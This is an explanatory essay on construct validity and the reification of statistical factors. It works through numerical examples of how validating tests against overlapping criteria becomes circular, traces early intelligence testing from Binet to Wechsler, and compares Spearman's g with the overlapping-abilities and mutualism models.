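# Construct validity and the reification of a statistical factor: how validating against outcomes can become circular

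## How a factor is computed and how its validation can become circular

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a construct, which is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or honesty. Psychologists infer constructs from scores or behaviour, so they need to argue that the scores reflect the intended trait and not another. The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing in the 1950s, but the problem arises wherever people measure something by proxy, including in the evaluation of AI systems.

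Researchers often arrive at a construct by giving people many tests, noticing that the scores rise and fall together, computing one variable, called a factor, that summarises what the tests share, and naming it after a trait. The best-known factor is g, the general factor that Charles Spearman proposed for human intelligence early in the twentieth century, and researchers now extract similar factors from the benchmark scores of AI models. To defend the name, a researcher usually shows that the factor predicts some outcome, such as school grades or supervisors' ratings. This outcome, called the criterion, stands in for the target, which is what the researcher originally wanted to know about.

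However, validating tests against grades is circular if grades reward the same narrow part of intelligence as the tests do, because the two will then agree whether or not either measures intelligence.

### From correlations to a factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1, a person's standing on one test determines their standing on the other, while at 0 the scores have no straight-line relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance (the spread of scores around their average) that the two tests share, so tests that correlate at 0.5 have a quarter of their variance in common. A battery of tests has a positive manifold when every pair of tests in it correlates positively.

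Standardising the scores gives each test an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance of five tests is 5. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of this total as possible, with the squared weights constrained to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and each test's loading is its correlation with that component.

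If all the correlations equal the same positive number r, the calculation is short. By symmetry, each of the k tests gets the weight 1/√k. The variance of a weighted sum is the total of all the entries in the correlation table, each multiplied by the weights of the two tests it belongs to. The table has k ones on its diagonal and k(k−1) entries of r elsewhere, and the weights multiply every entry by 1/k. So:

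variance of the first component = (k + k(k−1)r) / k = 1 + (k−1)r

share of the total variance = (1 + (k−1)r) / k

When every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance in the standardized scores. For five tests with r = 0.5, that is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. Each test loads about 0.77 on this component, and the other four components account for 10% each. *Graph of Graphs* (2023), a paper on graphical models, proves the same formula.

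The 60% is derived from the correlations alone, so it cannot depend on what produced them. A battery with no cause common to all five tests can give the same figure. Suppose there are ten independent, equally variable abilities, one for every possible trio of tests, and each ability contributes equally to the three tests in its trio. Each test score is then the sum of six abilities, any two tests share three of them, and every correlation is 3/6 = 0.5. The first component still accounts for 60% of the variance, just as it would if a single cause lay behind every score.

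A factor computed from random positive correlations can describe nearly as much variance as one computed from real test scores. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by a statistician, points out that a positive manifold algebraically guarantees a general factor on which every test loads positively. The essay then uses simulation to estimate how much variance such a factor describes. Across a thousand randomly generated tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. When the correlations were held between 0 and 0.5, the average fell to 29%. A large first factor therefore shows that the correlations are fairly strong, but not why they are.

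Factor analysis, in the strict sense, differs from principal components in the direction of the model. A component is a weighted sum of the tests. In a factor model, each test is a weighted copy of the factor plus a part that belongs to that test alone:

test = loading × factor + unique part

The factor has to reproduce only the correlations between different tests, since the unique parts account for the remaining variance. For five tests that all correlate at 0.5, one factor with loadings of √0.5, about 0.71, reproduces the correlations exactly and accounts for 50% of the variance, compared with 60% for the component. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a chapter of a psychometrics textbook from the Personality Project, gives a six-test example in which the component accounts for 52% and the factor for 45%. These percentages are close enough that people often interpret components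 and factors in the same way.

The factor equation looks like a claim that the factor causes the scores, but it shouldn't be read that way without further argument. Reification is treating a statistical summary as a real thing that causes the scores, without separate evidence that it exists. The ten-ability battery shows why good fit isn't enough, since one factor fits its correlations exactly even though no such thing lies behind them. Some factors may well correspond to a single real cause, but the correlations alone can't establish this. Philosophers of science call this kind of gap underdetermination, and *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (Johnson, 2014) examines the factor model as an instance of it.

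### Evidence for a construct when no criterion is good enough

Researchers who see this usually turn to a criterion outside the battery. According to Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, a history and critique of the idea, the standard way to judge whether a test was valid from about 1920 to 1950 was a single correlation between the test and a criterion. The psychologist Guilford stated this view most bluntly in 1946: "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". That is fine for some purposes. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts who will do good work.

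Validating a test against a criterion stops being adequate when no available criterion is authoritative. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed construct validity for tests meant to measure a quality that no available outcome or agreed body of content fully defines. One of their examples concerns "compulsive rigidity". Some patients count the dots on one figure of a drawing test, and a psychologist who wants to know whether this habit is a sign of rigidity uses a psychiatrist's rating of the trait as the criterion. But the psychiatrist may have based a particular patient's rating on seeing the patient lean over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good, or as poor, a sample of rigidity as straightening a blotter. If the two agree, they have something in common, but calling one of them "the criterion" doesn't make it more authoritative.

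Cronbach and Meehl replace the single correlation with a network of stated laws, some of them statistical, that link the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Successful predictions from this network support the interpretation of the test. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because the students who sweat might simply be the academically ambitious ones. So the investigator collects more evidence. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair thinking, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The weak correlation with vocational aims is important evidence against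 the ambition explanation, because academic ambition should go along with vocational aims and anxiety need not.

Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a researcher may treat factors as a convenient frame of reference, but held that anyone who calls them "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof. They also warned that high internal consistency, meaning strong correlations among a test's own items, can lower validity. It supports validity only if the theory of the trait implies that the items should correlate.

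Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Measures of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and measures of different constructs should correlate less (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

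Their classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. Yet a social subtest and a subtest of ordinary mental alertness correlated between 0.31 and 0.48 when both used the same kind of task, such as defining words. Someone who saw only the first set of correlations would have reported a positive manifold and perhaps a factor of social intelligence. The second set suggests that the subtests were mostly measuring ordinary test ability.

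### A narrow test that wins the validation contest

A small constructed example shows how a criterion can favour the wrong measure. Suppose an employer wants to know about competence, and competence consists in equal parts of A, skill with written problems, and B, skill with people. Let A and B be independent and standardised. The target is then

T = (A + B)/√2

where dividing by √2 keeps the variance at 1. The employer's test covers written problems only: X = 0.9A + noise. The criterion is the grade in a training course, and the course also happens to reward written problems only: Y = 0.6A + noise. The noise terms are independent of everything else and just large enough to give X and Y a variance of 1.

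With unit variances, each correlation is a product of weights. The test X and the grades Y share only A, so they correlate 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A perfect measure of competence, T itself, contains A with a weight of 1/√2, so it correlates with the grades only 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42. The narrow test has a higher validity coefficient than the perfect measure because half the variance of T comes from skill with people, which is unrelated to the grades.

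X correlates 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64 with the target, so it is still quite useful. But it correlates 0 with an outcome that depends only on B, such as how many clients come back. The employer could not have learned this from how well X predicts grades.

The natural response to a middling test is to add more of the same. Suppose the employer averages n tests built exactly like X, each with its own independent noise. The noise cancels, and reliability, the correlation to expect between two such averages made from fresh tests, goes up:

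| Tests of A in the average | Reliability | Correlation with grades (Y) | Correlation with competence (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

In the last row, an endless supply of written problems measures A perfectly. A correlates 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with T, so the employer cannot get a higher correlation with T from written problems.

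The usual statistics still look strong. Five such tests correlate 0.81 with each other, so by the formula above their first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.81)/5, or 85%, of the variance. An employer who labels this component "competence" has not reified anything, because in this example the scores do have a single real cause, A. But the label is wrong, which is a separate mistake from reification, and better evidence for a common cause would not correct it.

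A test of skill with people, W = 0.9B + noise, would help. The average of one X and one W correlates 0.90 with competence, which is higher than any number of written tests could reach, but it correlates only 0.38 with the grades, down from 0.54. W alone correlates 0 with the grades and with every other test in the battery. Any employer who selects tests by their validity coefficient, or by how well they correlate with the other tests, will therefore reject W.

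One simulation in *g, a Statistical Myth* deliberately reproduces a similar process. A single factor described 56% of the variance in five random variables, but one of them had a loading of only 0.28. Someone who believed the factor was a real trait might well drop that variable as a bad test. Without it, the share rose to 68%. The essay argues that psychological tests developed through a loop of this kind, in which new tests must correlate with the existing factor to be accepted, and their correlations then count as support for the factor. Such a loop can clearly work without anyone cheating, but judging whether intelligence testing developed this way requires looking at particular tests and outcomes.

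### Three kinds of overlap between a test and its criterion

The example depends on the test and the criterion sharing content, since both draw on A and not on B. This overlap is easy to miss when the two look different, as a one-hour test and a year of coursework do.

A shared method can also inflate the agreement between two measures. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a union of a trait and a method, so scores depend on both the trait and how people respond to the format, whatever trait it is meant to measure. They cite data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test was unreliable, which explains part of the gap, but even with the noise in both measures the correlation could have reached about 0.48. The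 children probably formed a general impression of each classmate that influenced every rating. The same problem may arise when a questionnaire is validated against another questionnaire, or a supervisor's rating against the same supervisor's rating of something else.

Shepard relays a case in which arm length appeared to predict how fast workers packed goods on an assembly line. The correlation arose because the examinees had to sit at an arbitrary distance from their materials, and it might have disappeared with a different chair.

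A test can also help to cause the outcome used to validate it. McClelland (1973), in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"*, complained that aptitude tests hold great power over young people by stamping some as qualified for college and others as less so. Suppose a college admits the top half of its applicants on a test whose scores are random, and everyone it admits graduates. Suppose also that a profession hires only those graduates, and two in five of them join it. Passing the test then correlates 0.5 with entering the profession, but only because the college used the test to decide who could become eligible.

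Comparing admitted people with rejected ones may lead a researcher to overrate a test, but studying only the admitted may lead them to underrate it. The scores of those admitted cover a narrower range, and this alone tends to shrink the correlation between a good test and later performance. Shepard gives the examples of the written driving test and the strength test for firefighters. Once everyone on the job has met the minimum, there is little reason to expect higher scores to go with better work.

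### Why overlap weakens evidence without refuting the measure

A second employer might use the same test X and check it against the same grades Y, but want to hire only for skill with written problems. This employer has an excellent test, which correlates 0.90 with the target, while the first employer has a mediocre one, at 0.64. Both get the same validity coefficient of 0.54, so neither can use it to tell which situation they are in or to argue against the test. The coefficient rules out only the possibility that X is pure noise.

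In practice, overlap is seldom total. Campbell and Fiske call independence a matter of degree, and they point out that a researcher can still learn something when two methods overlap somewhat. If a shared method raises all the correlations between two sets of ratings, the correlations for the same trait should still be higher than those for different traits, and the size of the difference is informative.

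The better remedy is to use an independent outcome, one that is related to the target but doesn't share the test's content, format or selection process. In the example, the number of returning clients would qualify, and it would reveal the problem with X. But it isn't enough by itself, because a test of only skill with people would predict returning clients better than a perfect measure of competence would. The employer would have replaced one narrow criterion with another. This is why Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions of many dissimilar outcomes than to predictions of similar ones. Suppose the number of returning clients depends on B as strongly as grades depend on A, and the employer averages the two outcomes with equal weight. The order then reverses, with the perfect measure of competence correlating 0.60 with the average and the written test only 0.38.

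To build that average, the employer already had to believe that skill with people is half of competence, a belief that no correlation in the example supports. Cronbach and Meehl found the same limit with aggressiveness. One psychologist takes the word to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility, so data that convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. They concluded that people who use a construct must accept substantially the same network before any public validation is possible.

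## Intelligence tests checked against schooling and earlier tests

In 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the schooling of children with mental disabilities. The commission decided that no child should enter a special class without an examination, but it didn't say what the examiners should ask. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon tried to fill this gap with a test. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), a collection of their papers in translation, describes a child who came to an asylum with four medical certificates, each with a different diagnosis: imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate.

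Binet and Simon wanted to replace the impressions of adults who knew a child with an exact measure of the child's intelligence, but they could compare a new test only with those impressions and the child's age.

### Binet's scale and the school

The scale consisted of short tasks, such as repeating digits or describing a picture, grouped by the age at which an average child could do them. Binet kept a task if the share of children who passed it rose quickly with age, and if children already known to be bright passed it more often than children of the same age known to be dull. In the 1911 version, a child's mental level started at the highest age for which they passed every task, and each harder task they passed added a fifth of a year. A child who passed all the six-year tasks and eight harder ones therefore had a mental level of 7.6 years.

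School affected the norms from the beginning. In her preface to Binet and Simon (1913), *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children*, the translator Clara Harrison Town explains that Binet and Simon standardised the scale on "pedagogically average" pupils, ten at each of the younger ages and fifteen at each of the older ones. At first, then, the norm for nine-year-olds was what those who were keeping up at school could do.

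The 1911 revision loosened this connection. Binet and Simon removed reading, dictation and copying a written model as too scholastic, along with three tasks that children learn at home, such as reciting the days of the week. They moved the eleven-year tasks up to twelve because children had found them too hard, and they stopped selecting pupils by school progress. Even so, they kept the tasks of naming the months and giving change, and they satisfied themselves that the new tasks did not change the results in any important way, which was already a check of a new version against an old one.

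Binet and Simon then compared mental level with school standing in about a hundred children, and found an average difference of only 0.7 years. But both figures rise with age, so they would be close even if the test measured little besides age. Of the 97 children whose school standing they list, 64 were in the right class for their age, 29 were a year ahead or behind, three were two years behind and one was three years behind. A test that reported only each child's age would therefore have differed from school standing by 0.39 years on average, which is closer agreement than the scale achieved.

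Another of their comparisons is better evidence because it measures each child against others of the same age. Of 24 children who were behind at school, 14 scored below average for their age and only one above. Of 65 who were on schedule, 16 scored below average and 16 above. Test scores and progress at school clearly reflected something in common.

It is less clear that they had intelligence in common, at least as Binet and Simon understood it. Binet and Simon defined intelligence as adaptation to one's environment and praised a teacher who wrote that it serves above all "to live". They also took these figures as new proof that the first in school are likely to be the first in life, but they had followed nobody beyond school.

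When a pupil's test and school levels differed, they looked for the fault in the school record. At one school they examined six pupils whose levels were two years apart. One had been put in too advanced a class to fill a vacancy, three who did better on the test than in school were lazy, and two remained unexplained. These explanations may well be right, but a lazy pupil whose levels agreed would have gone unnoticed, so the search could only make the test look better.

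Binet and Simon also had good reasons to distrust teachers. About forty teachers answered a questionnaire on how often they misjudged a pupil's intelligence, and their estimates ranged from one pupil in a thousand to one in three. Three others came to the laboratory to examine unfamiliar children however they liked. One of them gave different marks to two identical answers and admitted thinking one of the children was brighter.

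### Checking new tests against old ones

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, adapted Binet's scale for American children and published the result in 1916 as the Stanford-Binet. It popularised the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which is mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. Terman tested about a thousand children from schools of average social standing, excluded the foreign-born, and rearranged the tasks three times until the average child of each age scored close to 100. He dropped three of Binet's 54 tasks and moved 32 to another age. The final scale had 90 tasks.

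Agreement on the average score couldn't count in the test's favour, because Terman had rearranged the tasks until he got it. To decide whether a task measured intelligence, he divided the children of each age into three groups by their IQ on the scale itself: below 90, 90 to 109, and 110 or above. A task was acceptable if the top group passed it much more often than the bottom group. This excludes tasks unrelated to the rest, but it would also exclude a good measure of some part of intelligence that the scale had missed, like the test of skill with people that the employer rejected in the earlier example. Terman recognised that the validity of tasks chosen this way depends on the validity of the scale as a whole.

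To check the scale as a whole, Terman compared IQ with teachers' grades for the school work of 504 of the children. The two agreed fairly well, with serious disagreement in about one case in ten. Terman attributed most of these disagreements to teachers who had forgotten to allow for a child's age. An older child who is repeating a class may do average work for that class and still be well behind for their age. The explanation is sensible, but Terman was again using the test to correct the criterion that was supposed to support it.

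By 1937, when Terman and Maud Merrill revised the scale, the earlier test had become a criterion too. Gökhan Akbay's *Psychometric Intelligence Research* (2025), a philosophical history of the field, reports that they evaluated the revision's validity by how well it agreed with the original Stanford-Binet. According to the Science Museum Group, Terman and Merrill intended the revision to be more powerful, more reliable, more objective and better standardised. Even if it met all four aims, it would still not measure anything the original had missed.

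Agreement with an older test also passes on less of its validity than one might expect. Suppose the old test correlates 0.50 with some outcome, and the new test correlates 0.90 with the old one. If a and b are these two correlations, the correlation between the new test and the outcome must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here means anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point without the formula. A new test can take over the old one's record only if the two correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own.

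The practice of checking new tests against earlier ones continued after 1937. In *Gould on the Mismeasure of Man*, Gould says the Stanford-Binet became the primary criterion for judging the mass-marketed written tests that followed.

David Wechsler, the chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, built his own scale, published in 1939, because the Stanford-Binet relied too heavily on language to be fair to many adults. He also replaced the quotient, because Stanford-Binet scores spread out differently at different ages. Someone two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) below average had an IQ of 76 at age six but 84 at age fourteen. Wechsler defined IQ by how many standard deviations a person scored from the average of their own age group. This fixed the inconsistency but gave no new evidence about what the scores measured.

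As Akbay recounts, Wechsler objected that a correlation with an earlier test is useful only to people who already trust the earlier test. He also asked how school progress could validate a test that Binet had created to improve on teachers' assessments, and he had similar doubts about ratings by army officers and managers. Yet he relied on the same criteria for his own scale. He may have had good reason to, since a doubtful criterion is better than none and a test that matched none of the available criteria would be hard to defend. But his objections applied to his own evidence as much as to Terman's.

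### Equal units from an assumed curve

About a third of the 905 children Terman tested, aged 5 to 14, had IQs between 96 and 105, and the number of children fell almost evenly above and below that range. In 1916 Terman treated this distribution as a discovery about intelligence, and concluded that no natural line separates the normal child from the "feeble-minded" one or from the genius.

By 1937 Terman and Merrill had seen that the shape of the distribution of intelligence depended on an assumption. A centimetre is the same length anywhere on a ruler, but mental tests yield only passes and failures, so the tester has to decide how far apart two tasks are in difficulty. Suppose 50% of children pass task P, 16% pass task Q and 2.3% pass task R. If intelligence follows the normal curve, these tasks lie at 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the average, and the step from P to Q equals the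 step from Q to R. If the logarithm of intelligence follows the normal curve instead, the same tasks could lie at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which makes the second step almost three times as large as the first. Every child passes and fails the same tasks in both cases, so no one can tell from the results which scale is right.

Terman and Merrill openly acknowledged that an equal-unit scale would have let them find out whether intelligence is normally distributed, but that they could make such a scale only by assuming that it is. They compared their position to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". Akbay also cites the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who observed in 1942 that a tester can produce many different distributions by choosing the difficulty of the items.

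The bell curve of IQ scores is therefore not evidence that intelligence is normally distributed, and a ten-point gap need not mean the same difference in intelligence everywhere on the scale. Stretching the scale does not change how people rank, however, and ranking people was the tests' main practical use.

The treatment of sex differences changed in a similar way. In 1916 girls scored two or three points higher than boys at most ages up to 13, and Terman thought the advantage was probably real because teachers' estimates and school progress also favored girls. In 1937 he and Merrill removed tests that were relatively less "fair" to one sex. This may have been reasonable, but equal averages on the later scale would then partly reflect the removal, so they would not be independent evidence that the sexes are equal.

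### Defining intelligence as what the tests test

One way to avoid the circularity is to stop claiming that the tests measure anything beyond themselves. Psychologists in the early 1920s had no agreed definition of intelligence to check a test against. One contribution to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, for example, listed three components of intelligence, including the capacity to inhibit an instinctive response. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring (1923) proposed starting from what testers had observed. People's scores differ, and the differences persist on retesting and are much the same on another test. Boring concluded that "Intelligence is what the tests test".

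Boring meant this line as a starting point, to be kept until further observation justified a broader definition, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession. His method for broadening the definition was to correlate test scores with other capacities. He took a correlation to mean that the capacity depended partly on intelligence. Boring wrote that a correlation of 60 percent would mean the capacity was roughly 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. This overstates the share of intelligence, since a correlation of 0.60 corresponds to 36% of the variance.

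Defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure removes the validity problem, because the tests then can't be wrong about intelligence. But it also removes the reason for testing. A school that moves a child into a special class wants to know how the child will cope with lessons, and the child's capacity to take tests matters only if it helps predict that. Taken strictly, the definition would also give each test its own intelligence, since no two tests correlate perfectly.

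Boring went further in the same article. He described intelligence as a common factor in many abilities, compared it to power in physics, and argued that it is largely predetermined by the age of five. He presented these as findings about tested intelligence, but a common factor that resembles power is more than a score. Later psychologists stopped limiting their claims to tested intelligence. Gignac, in *Defining Intelligence*, reports broad agreement that intelligence is a psychological construct. If it is, researchers again have to show that the tests measure it.

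### A closed circuit, or a legitimate bootstrap?

Akbay argues that defining, measuring and explaining intelligence each refined the others without an outside check, which he calls "degenerate bootstrapping". In his account, Binet and Terman both thought of intelligence as a high-level capacity for abstract thought and judgement that shows in school-like tasks. Tests made of such tasks agreed with school grades because exams have similar content. Occupational status, another common criterion, depends heavily on education. Later tests had to agree with earlier ones. Theorists then derived factors from the correlations among the tests, named them largely by looking at the items, and used the resulting theory to judge new tests. When Alan Kaufman based a battery on theories of how the brain processes information, critics complained that it didn't measure the abilities in the dominant factor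 theory.

Akbay accepts bootstrapping in principle, since a young science has to begin with poor definitions and poor instruments and can improve them together, as happened with thermometers. He objects that intelligence testing never found what the philosopher William Wimsatt calls robustness, meaning several independent ways of detecting the same thing. The tests became more reliable and less biased, but in his view they didn't lead to a better understanding of intelligence.

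This account of how the tests developed is convincing, but it doesn't establish that the tests are wrong. Although exams and IQ tests have similar content, pupils might do well on both because they are intelligent in a much wider sense.

Cronbach and Meehl had defended this kind of development seventy years earlier. In their view, a researcher starts with a vague concept and a rough criterion, finds another measure that agrees with the criterion but is more reliable or fits better with other observations, and eventually trusts the new measure more. Their first example is temperature, where the thermometer displaced the sense of touch. Their second is Binet's scale, which psychologists would have discarded, as they had discarded reaction time, if its scores had not agreed with teachers' judgements. But if three teachers today complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and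 Meehl would keep the score, provided there was no testing error, and ask what was holding back the child's work or distorting the teachers' view.

Teachers' judgements can soundly be used to validate a test that measures intelligence better than they do. Suppose intelligence has a weight of 0.9 in the test and only 0.6 in teachers' judgements, because teachers are swayed by charm, neatness and other things that don't affect the test. The two then correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The judgements are accurate enough to show that the test measures intelligence to some degree, although the test measures it much better. Requiring a perfect criterion first would have made this progress impossible. Binet and Simon's evidence on how teachers judge pupils makes such a gap in accuracy quite plausible.

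However, the employer example also had a validity coefficient of 0.54, and there the test and the grades shared only a narrow skill with written problems. The argument for trusting the test over the teachers depends on their errors being independent. If both overrate well-schooled children, part of their agreement comes from that shared error.

Telling the two situations apart requires children on whom the test and the teachers disagree, and an outcome that schooling doesn't determine. If this outcome correlates 0.5 with intelligence and is unrelated to the errors in either measure, then on Cronbach and Meehl's reading the test will correlate 0.45 with it and the teachers' judgement 0.30. The best prediction from both measures gives the test a weight of 0.41 and the judgement only 0.08, so where they disagree, the outcome will mostly follow the test. If the test and the judgement share only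 scholastic skill, and the outcome depends on other parts of intelligence, both weights will be zero.

Later school grades can't serve as the outcome because scholastic skill would predict them just as intelligence would, so the weights would be the same whichever of the two the test measures. As in the earlier examples, the opportunity to succeed must not have depended on the test score, and more than one outcome is needed.

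### Cases where the score and other evidence disagreed

A few cases in the early literature come close to checking a test against something other than school standing. Binet and Simon describe Dufour, a twelve-year-old who was far behind at school but scored at the level of his age. He had grown up in the country, had often been ill and had been at school for only six months. They later learned that he was catching up quickly, so his score had been a better guide to his progress than his class placement. But his teacher had already blamed his circumstances, so it isn't clear that the test improved on the teacher's judgement. The outcome was also still school learning.

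Terman's adult sample included 30 business men with almost no schooling, who scored as well as pupils in the last two years of high school. If the scale had measured only what schools teach, these men should have done much worse, so the result is evidence against the crudest version of the circularity objection. The result doesn't show that scores track success in business, which would require a comparison with equally unschooled men who were less successful.

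Wechsler initially supported his scale by showing that people with brain damage or intellectual disability, conditions that schooling clearly doesn't determine, scored lower. But McClelland points out that brain-damaged people do worse on almost any test, so the result is weak evidence that Wechsler's scale measures intelligence in particular.

Boring also mentioned army surgeons who scored low on the tests although nobody questioned their knowledge and skill. He kept his view of the tests and suggested that these surgeons had become competent relatively late. That may be true, but he gave no evidence of how long it had taken them.

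## The general factor of intelligence and what could cause it

When Boring called intelligence a common factor in many abilities, he repeated an idea Charles Spearman had published in 1904. Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. He proposed that every test score is the sum of a general part, g, which contributes to all the tests, and a part specific to that test. This proposal could turn out to be false, even though any set of tests that all correlate positively with one another (a positive manifold) is guaranteed to yield a general factor.

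### A prediction that failed

Spearman's model is the factor equation given earlier, with g as the only factor. Each test's specific part, which includes random error, is unrelated to g and to every other specific part. Two tests therefore share only g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Among people with the same g, scores would differ only in their specific parts, so the correlations would be zero.

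Spearman couldn't observe anyone's g, but he could test his model because it constrains the correlations between tests. For example, if four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, tests 1 and 2 correlate 0.72 and tests 3 and 4 correlate 0.42, and the product of these correlations is 0.302. Pairing test 1 with 3 and test 2 with 4 gives the same product (0.63 × 0.48), as does pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 (0.54 × 0.56), because each is the product of all four loadings. If tests 1 and 2 also relied on vocabulary, and this raised their correlation to 0.80, the first product would rise to 0.336 and no longer match the others, so the model would fail.

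In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that Spearman's own data came close to passing this check, but larger and more varied data sets clearly failed it. Kovacs and Conway (2016) explain in *Process Overlap Theory* that they failed because some groups of tests, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlate more strongly with one another than with tests such as mental rotation.

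In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to do without g and described seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation. But these abilities also correlated with one another, and Carroll (1995) points out in a commentary on Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* that Thurstone came to accept a general factor above them. In the hierarchical models that followed, tests load on group factors such as verbal ability, and the group factors load on g. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates that g accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in a diverse battery of tests.

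The new g is much harder to refute than Spearman's. If a model fits badly, a researcher can add another group factor, and positive correlations among the group factors guarantee a general factor above them, just as they do for tests. The factor at the top also may not be a mental ability. Shalizi imagines three skills that depend on separate parts of the brain and separate genes, where practicing one doesn't improve the others. Nutrition, illness and schooling could still make them correlate. The general factor would then reflect a common cause, the quality of a child's upbringing, but it would be wrong to call that cause "general intelligence".

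### Many abilities that overlap

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson published a rival explanation in 1916. He supposed that the mind has very many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Tests would then correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities, as in the ten-ability battery described earlier.

Suppose there are 10,000 such abilities, all equally variable, and four tests use random samples of 8,100, 6,400, 4,900 and 3,600 of them. The first two tests share about 0.81 × 0.64, or 51.84%, of the pool, which is 5,184 abilities. The correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they each use.

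| Pair of tests | Spearman: product of loadings | Thomson: shared abilities | Thomson: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 5,184 | 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 3,969 | 3,969 / 6,300 = 0.63 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 2,916 | 2,916 / 5,400 = 0.54 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
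| 3 and 4 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |

The correlations are identical, so these scores pass Spearman's check even though no general ability exists. Here, a loading of 0.9 means only that the test uses 81% of the pool.

Shalizi simulated a messier version with eleven tests, the same number as in Wechsler's revised adult scale. The tests drew on 2,766 abilities, of which 500 were shared and the rest were each specific to one test. Only three abilities were used in all eleven. In the scores of 1,000 simulated people, one factor described 48% of the variance, every test loaded above 0.4 on it, and a single factor was adequate by a standard check. Over a thousand repetitions, one factor described 29% of the variance on average.

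This simulation is more informative than the earlier one with random correlations, because Thomson's model also explains where the positive correlations could come from. However, Shalizi doesn't offer the model as a serious account of thought, and he concedes that its simulated scores fit a single factor too well, since real test batteries such as Wechsler's fail the check that those scores passed.

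*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi by the blogger Dalliard, gives a better objection, taken from Arthur Jensen, the leading modern defender of g. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability but spares another that normally correlates highly with it. In the example above, an injury that destroyed everything test 1 uses would also destroy 81% of what test 2 uses, so it is hard to explain how the second ability could survive. Jensen's side compares the brain to two electric motors that run off one battery. Both motors slow down as the battery runs low, but either can break while the other keeps working.

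Kovacs and Conway cite the same injuries as evidence against g. If people solved vocabulary and rotation problems with one general ability, brain damage couldn't ruin their performance on only one type of problem. Both arguments seem right. Together they are evidence against Thomson's large random samples and against a single ability that people use for everything, but they are consistent with a property of the whole brain, such as speed or efficiency, that affects many separate abilities.

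### Abilities that help one another grow

A common cause isn't needed if abilities strengthen each other during childhood. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, built a model of this process, called mutualism, from equations that biologists use for species in an ecosystem:

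dxᵢ/dt = bᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + bᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The level of ability i is xᵢ, and bᵢ sets how fast it grows. In the first term, growth slows as the ability approaches its own limit Kᵢ, which might reflect the size of a neural system. The second term adds the help from every other ability j, with strength Mᵢⱼ. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus a small share of all the others.

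In their main simulation there were 16 abilities, every M was 0.05, and each person's 16 limits were independent of one another. Solving the equations gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

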